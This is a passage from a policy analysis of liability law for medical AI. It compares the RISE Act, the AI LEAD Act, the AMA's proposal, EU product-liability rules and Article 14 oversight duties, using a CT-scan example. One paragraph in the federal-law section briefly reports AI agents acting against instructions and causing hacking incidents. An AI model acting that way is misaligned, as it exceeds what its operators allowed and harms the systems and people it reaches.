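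Software can also display its level of confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a design that gives physicians the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal for each case is probably more useful. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A signal on one doubtful scan at least shows them where to spend their time, provided that the confidence level is lower when the software is more likely to be wrong. Written explanations are riskier, because a fluent one can increase trust in a wrong answer.

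The duty to warn gives vendors a reason to tell doctors about their software's known weaknesses, because doing so strengthens the learned intermediary defence. But a vendor may be able to meet that duty in the manual, without showing any uncertainty on the screen. A patient could argue that a confidence signal was a reasonable alternative design, though this would be much harder to win in a state that applied the Restatement's special test for prescription devices.

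Limiting workload is mainly up to the hospital, which could be negligent if it gave radiologists more scans than they could safely read. The vendor has little to gain from preventing overload, especially if its contract already makes the hospital promise human review. Its software could still help by directing radiologists to the cases that need attention, as in the Swedish trial, or by alerting managers when someone approves 50 reports in ten minutes. The Key Largo jury heard a similar argument about monitoring drivers' attention, so a vendor that left out such a feature might face the same claim.

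Hospitals could keep up clinicians' skills by scheduling regular sessions without AI, but this is harder for tort law to encourage. Courts compare a doctor with competent peers, so if every radiologist gets worse at reading scans without AI, the standard of care may fall too.

To find out whether any of these measures works, a hospital would need to save the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. It could then count how often the AI's answer led clinicians to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct answer. It could also mix in old scans with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong AI results, to see how many of the errors radiologists caught. Good results would help a vendor or hospital defend itself, but bad ones would show that it knew its supervision was nominal, so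 a vendor that expects bad results has a legal reason not to run the test.

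## Which changes to liability law are proposed, and which designs would they favour?

A vendor has little reason to check how well radiologists supervise its software when they and their hospital pay for most of the errors that radiologists miss. Lawmakers could change this by shifting who pays. One bill in Congress would remove the vendor's liability when a professional uses its product, and another would make the vendor easier to sue. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to protect the professional instead. New European rules on defective products are about to take effect.

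### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act). It would make AI developers immune from civil liability for their products' errors when a "learned professional" in a field such as medicine, law, finance or engineering uses the product to serve a client. Like the learned intermediary doctrine, the bill relies on a trained person between the product and the person it might harm. But the doctrine defeats only claims about warnings, while the bill would also block claims about negligence and defective design.

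A learned professional is someone who has specialised training, holds a licence or similar authorisation, owes clients a duty of care under professional standards, and "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools such as AI. This last requirement could matter a great deal where supervision is nominal. If a radiologist approved hundreds of normal reports in an hour, the patient could argue that the radiologist exercised no independent judgment, so the vendor has no immunity. The vendor would reply that the definition describes a type of person, and that radiologists as a profession do exercise judgment. The text supports either reading. The patient's reading would give vendors a strong reason to make sure that radiologists really look at the scans, while the vendor's might require only a signature.

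To qualify for immunity, the developer must publish two documents before it releases the product, and keep them up to date:

- The model card describes the training data, test methods, performance, intended uses and limitations, at least as rigorously as the developer's competitors do.
- The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include hidden instructions that the model receives before a user's question, and the guidance given to people who rated its answers during training.

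The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes. The CT vendor, for example, would have to tell radiologists if its software often missed bleeds in patients who had recently had brain surgery. But the bill sets no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could disclose a poor error rate and still be immune.

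The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. It loses its immunity only if it misses the deadline and the delay causes a later injury. Suppose the vendor learns on June 1 that its software fails on images from a certain scanner. A patient injured on June 20 could not sue the vendor, but one injured on July 10 could if the vendor still had not updated its documents and a warning would have led the radiologist to catch the bleed.

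The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and state claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation would still be allowed. The fraud claim against the developer in *Sampson*, the heart screening case, could therefore proceed. Ruby Lowe's claims against Cerner would probably fail if the misleading order screen had been part of an AI product and Cerner had published the required documents, because a surgeon was using the software to treat a patient.

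Lummis's bill would give no immunity for a system used without a professional, because the immunity depends on a professional remaining answerable for the result. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) explains that professionals would keep their legal duty to verify an AI system's output and stand behind their advice. When a patient follows a chatbot's advice at home, no professional has that duty, so immunity could leave the patient with nobody to sue.

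The autonomous CT software should fail the test for the same reason, but its vendor could argue that the emergency doctor, a learned professional, "used" the software by relying on the normal report and sending the patient home. The bill does not define "use" or require that the professional be able to check the output. If courts accepted this argument, the immunity would cover many autonomous products sold to hospitals, and the bill would do little to favour advisory designs.

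Otherwise, the bill would strongly reward an advisory design. In the earlier comparison of 10,000 scans, the autonomous version costs its vendor $10 million in compensation. An immune vendor would pay nothing for the advisory version, whether the radiologists caught one of the software's misses or 12. It might still improve its software to win customers, but liability would give it no direct reason to. If each defendant owes only its own share, a patient with a $1 million injury might be unable to collect the vendor's $200,000, and the bill does not address who should bear that loss.

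The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Congress had not enacted it by December 1, 2025, when it was supposed to take effect.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over careless design, poor warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Developers could no longer defend themselves by arguing that their software is a service rather than a product. They could still raise the free-speech argument from the *Garcia* chatbot case, since Congress cannot override the First Amendment.

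The bill addresses some of the problems patients have had in proving defects. Its definition of design includes the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviour that emerges in the system. The patient would still usually have to identify a reasonable alternative design. However, a court could infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from something else. A radiologist's carelessness would not defeat that inference unless it was the only cause.

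Warnings would have to suit the product's "ordinary user". For the CT software, that is presumably a radiologist, so the vendor could still write its warnings in technical language. A consumer chatbot's ordinary user is a member of the public, so a warning that only a doctor understood would be inadequate. The bill does not mention the learned intermediary doctrine, and it overrides state law only where the two conflict, so the doctrine might survive in some form.

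The deployer, which in the CT example is the hospital, would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the software or intentionally misused it. This would give the vendor a reason to label its product as advisory, because a hospital that then let the software clear scans by itself would be going against the intended use. But the vendor could still be liable for misuse it should have foreseen, so the label would be a weak defence if the vendor's logs showed radiologists approving reports every two seconds.

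The hospital would also have to cover any damages that an insolvent developer could not pay. Patients could then recover the $7 million left unpaid by the start-up in the earlier example, and hospitals would have a reason to demand proof of insurance before buying autonomous software from a small company.

The bill would ban contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. The ban might cover a $60,000 cap on what the vendor owes the hospital, as well as the $200 cap that Doctronic once put in its terms for patients. It is less clear whether it covers hold harmless clauses, since these leave the vendor liable to the patient.

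The AI LEAD Act would reduce the advantage of an advisory design without removing it. If easier proof raised the vendor's share of the compensation from 20 to 60 percent, the advisory version would still be cheaper for the vendor, as the earlier comparison showed. But the vendor would save $300,000, rather than $100,000, for each overlooked error it fixed.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* includes endorsements from the Transparency Coalition and the children's advocacy group Fairplay that emphasise harm to families more than medical errors. The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that this raises concerns about fairness and due process. The bill was still in committee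 in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

### The doctors' proposal

The AMA rejects the RISE Act's premise that the professional should answer for the AI's mistakes. In November 2026 it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The AMA repeated its demand that hospitals, insurers and others who make doctors use a particular AI product take responsibility for the resulting errors.

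One of the AMA's examples is an AI system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to verify what information the system used, which makes the case for protection stronger than in the CT example, where a radiologist can look at the scan. Hospitals generally agree that developers should monitor their systems' performance. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has urged the FDA not to add monitoring requirements disproportionate to a product's risk.

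The protection depends on what "as intended" means. The vendor writes the instructions and could require the radiologist to examine every scan independently and disregard the software's result if in doubt. A radiologist who missed a bleed might then have failed to use the software as intended, and so would lose the protection when it was needed. A legislature could avoid this by protecting any radiologist who took reasonable care, but such a radiologist already has a defence to malpractice.

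The table shows what the vendor would pay for the advisory version under different rules. The last row is for a rule that protects both the radiologists and the hospital, so the vendor would pay for every missed bleed. The vendor would pay $10 million for the autonomous version under every rule.

| Rule for the advisory version | Vendor pays if 1 miss is caught | Vendor pays if 12 misses are caught |
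|---|---|---|
| Vendor bears 20 percent of the compensation | $1.9m | $0.8m |
| RISE Act immunity | $0 | $0 |
| Vendor bears all the compensation | $9.5m | $4.0m |

As in the earlier comparison, a vendor that pays all the compensation would agree to the hospital dropping radiologists who catch only one miss, but would insist on keeping those who catch 12. Protecting doctors from liability would therefore encourage hospitals to keep them where they prevent many injuries and replace them elsewhere.

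The American Medical Association (AMA) may not welcome that result. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* describes policies, adopted at the association's June 2026 annual meeting, under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. The AMA's liability proposal would remove one of the vendor's main reasons for following that principle. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits might also check the software less carefully, which would make them easier to replace.

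### Would federal law override state claims?

Because most tort law is state law, Congress could also change vendors' incentives by overriding it. A moratorium on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill would have done this broadly. According to the business news site PYMNTS, it would have barred states from placing "legal impediments" on AI, including rules on design and liability. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The RISE Act would displace only state liability claims, and only when a professional uses the product.

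A later proposal, the Great American AI Act, would leave tort claims alone. The draft bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that this restriction would expire after three years and that people could still bring product liability and other common-law claims. The patient in the CT example could still sue. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) calls the draft "disastrous" because it would limit the states while relying on a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass protections. The sponsors have since introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington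 Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Two Senate drafts would create a federal duty of care:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March 2026 would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI rules but allow states to give people more protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
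- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

A duty to prevent catastrophes would do little for a patient whose brain bleed was missed. The negotiators' bill could still hurt that patient if its override extended to ordinary negligence and product liability claims, but it is impossible to judge whether it would without the bill's text.

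The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing US law covers harm by AI agents that act against instructions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both the developer and the operator of an agent liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If developers stayed liable for agents that others operate, they would have a reason to build in limits, such as requiring approval before an agent enters another company's system.

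Some advocates are trying to change state law instead. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also authorise joint and several liability among the companies in the supply chain. A small CT program would probably not count as a frontier model. But if a hospital's chatbot ran on a frontier model, an injured patient could sue the model's developer, which can usually pay more than the company that built the chatbot.

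None of these federal proposals is close to becoming law. They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027, and both Lummis and Durbin are leaving the Senate. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and may try to clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). That makes a bill like the AI LEAD Act more likely than one like the RISE Act, although President Trump could veto either.

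### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has already decided that software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under rules from 1985. A patient must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

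The directive makes defects easier to prove. If a patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. American courts already allow extensive disclosure once a lawsuit begins, but many European courts have not. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
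- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that what is to be presumed is likely. For example, the CT patient might show that the bleed was large and that competing programs flagged it. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show that its software misses 5 percent of bleeds, as it had told hospitals, and that no better software existed. The court would then have to decide whether patients are entitled to expect more. It might expect more of software that reads scans without a radiologist than of software that supports one, which would favour the supporting design.

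The directive weakens another advantage of that version. The manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same even if someone else, such as a radiologist, contributed to the injury. A patient with a €1 million loss could collect all of it from the vendor even if the radiologist was mostly to blame, and no contract can remove that right. The vendor may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. If it recovers 80 percent, it ends up about where it was in the worked comparison, but it has to pay the patient first and bears the loss if the hospital cannot pay.

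Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive does not normally bind private companies directly, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older law. Countries can also differ on whether a manufacturer escapes liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time. Finland and Luxembourg rejected that defence under the 1985 rules, and the new directive allows them to keep doing so. Britain kept the 1985 rules when it left the EU, and the Law Commission of England and Wales began reviewing them in 2025.

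In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which could have included claims against hospitals. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's carelessness and what the AI did. But its preamble excluded cases in which a person acted on advice from the AI, on the grounds that such harm is no harder to trace than an ordinary human mistake. A patient in the autonomous CT case could have used the presumption, but a patient in the advisory case probably could not. This would have given vendors and hospitals another reason to prefer AI that only advises. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected to the withdrawal.

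### A duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates design directly. Under Article 14, a provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. AI in medical devices is generally high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment, as most diagnostic software does. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

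The oversight Article 14 requires depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, and a person does not have to approve each case. The autonomous CT software could therefore comply if radiologists monitored its error rate and could switch it off. An advisory version could break the rule if its screen hid the scan behind three menus and made approval the default.

Once these duties apply, they could strengthen claims under the Product Liability Directive. If a radiologist missed a bleed because the software made effective oversight impossible, the patient could argue that the vendor broke a mandatory safety rule and that the court must therefore presume a defect. Supervision in name only would then add to the vendor's liability, if the design was at fault. If oversight failed because the hospital gave its radiologists too many scans, the presumption would probably not help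 the patient.

### Different rules for assistance and replacement

In a 2020 essay for the Brookings Institution, Frank Pasquale proposed strict liability for AI that replaces a professional and a more forgiving standard for AI that assists one. The stricter standard would apply because patients lose the protection of a doctor's judgment when a machine takes over.

In the CT example, the vendor of the autonomous version would pay for missed bleeds even if it had been careful, while the vendor of the advisory version would pay only if it had been negligent. A careful vendor might then pay nothing for the advisory version, as under the RISE Act, which would strengthen the financial incentive to keep a radiologist whether or not that radiologist caught anything. The proposal avoids this problem only if courts look at how people use the software. If radiologists approve its reports in bulk, the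 software has replaced them in practice, and strict liability would give the vendor a reason to prevent bulk approval.

Some products both assist professionals and replace them. In the Swedish breast screening trial, software helped one radiologist read most of the mammograms and took the place of a second. If the software and the remaining radiologist missed a cancer that the second would have seen, the patient would say that the software had replaced a professional, while the vendor would say that it had assisted the one who remained.

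### Joint liability as a common enterprise

Another approach would treat the vendor, hospital and clinician as a single enterprise, so an injured patient would not have to prove which of them was at fault. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested this kind of liability for the companies behind driverless cars in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). In the CT software example, the patient could collect the whole $1 million from any of the three, and they would divide the loss afterwards.

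The effect on design would depend on how they divided it. If the division followed fault, the vendor would still gain from having a radiologist to blame. If the law instead fixed the shares in advance, with the vendor and the hospital side each paying half under either design, the autonomous version would cost the vendor $5 million. The advisory version would cost it $4.75 million if the radiologists caught one miss and $2 million if they caught 12. The vendor would save more as the radiologists caught more errors, and would gain very little from a radiologist who signed without checking.

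A vendor that pays a fixed half of each loss has less reason to prevent it than one that pays in full. Careful radiologists might also object to sharing liability for software they did not choose. One possible answer is Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler's 1994 proposal that hospitals take over their doctors' malpractice liability. The vendor and the hospital could then form the enterprise without the individual radiologist.

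### Compensation without fault

Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argued in *Health Care Analysis* in 2021 that medical AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation. A fund would pay injured patients without anyone having to decide whether the doctor, hospital or vendor had made the mistake. New Zealand already compensates many treatment injuries this way and bars most lawsuits over them. Britain has taken a smaller step for self-driving cars by making the insurer pay the victim first.

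The United States has had a fund for vaccine injuries since the late 1980s. A family like the Reyeses would now have to file a claim with the fund before suing the manufacturer. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, and the rate is the same whether a vaccine causes many injuries or few.

A similar flat tax on CT scans would compensate patients but give vendors no reason to prefer a safer design. The autonomous version would save the hospital $1 million in radiologists' time. If those radiologists would have caught 12 misses, the fund would pay another $6 million, most of it from taxes on other hospitals' scans. If the fund instead based each product's charge on the injuries it caused, the vendor and hospital would bear the full cost of either version. They would then keep the radiologists if they caught 12 misses, but not if they caught only one.

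To set those charges, the fund would have to know how often each product led to an injury. It would also have to decide which patients had a bleed that was visible on the scan and treatable at the time, a question courts already struggle with. But it would receive claims from many hospitals, including from patients who would never have sued, and could notice that one program kept missing the same kind of bleed.
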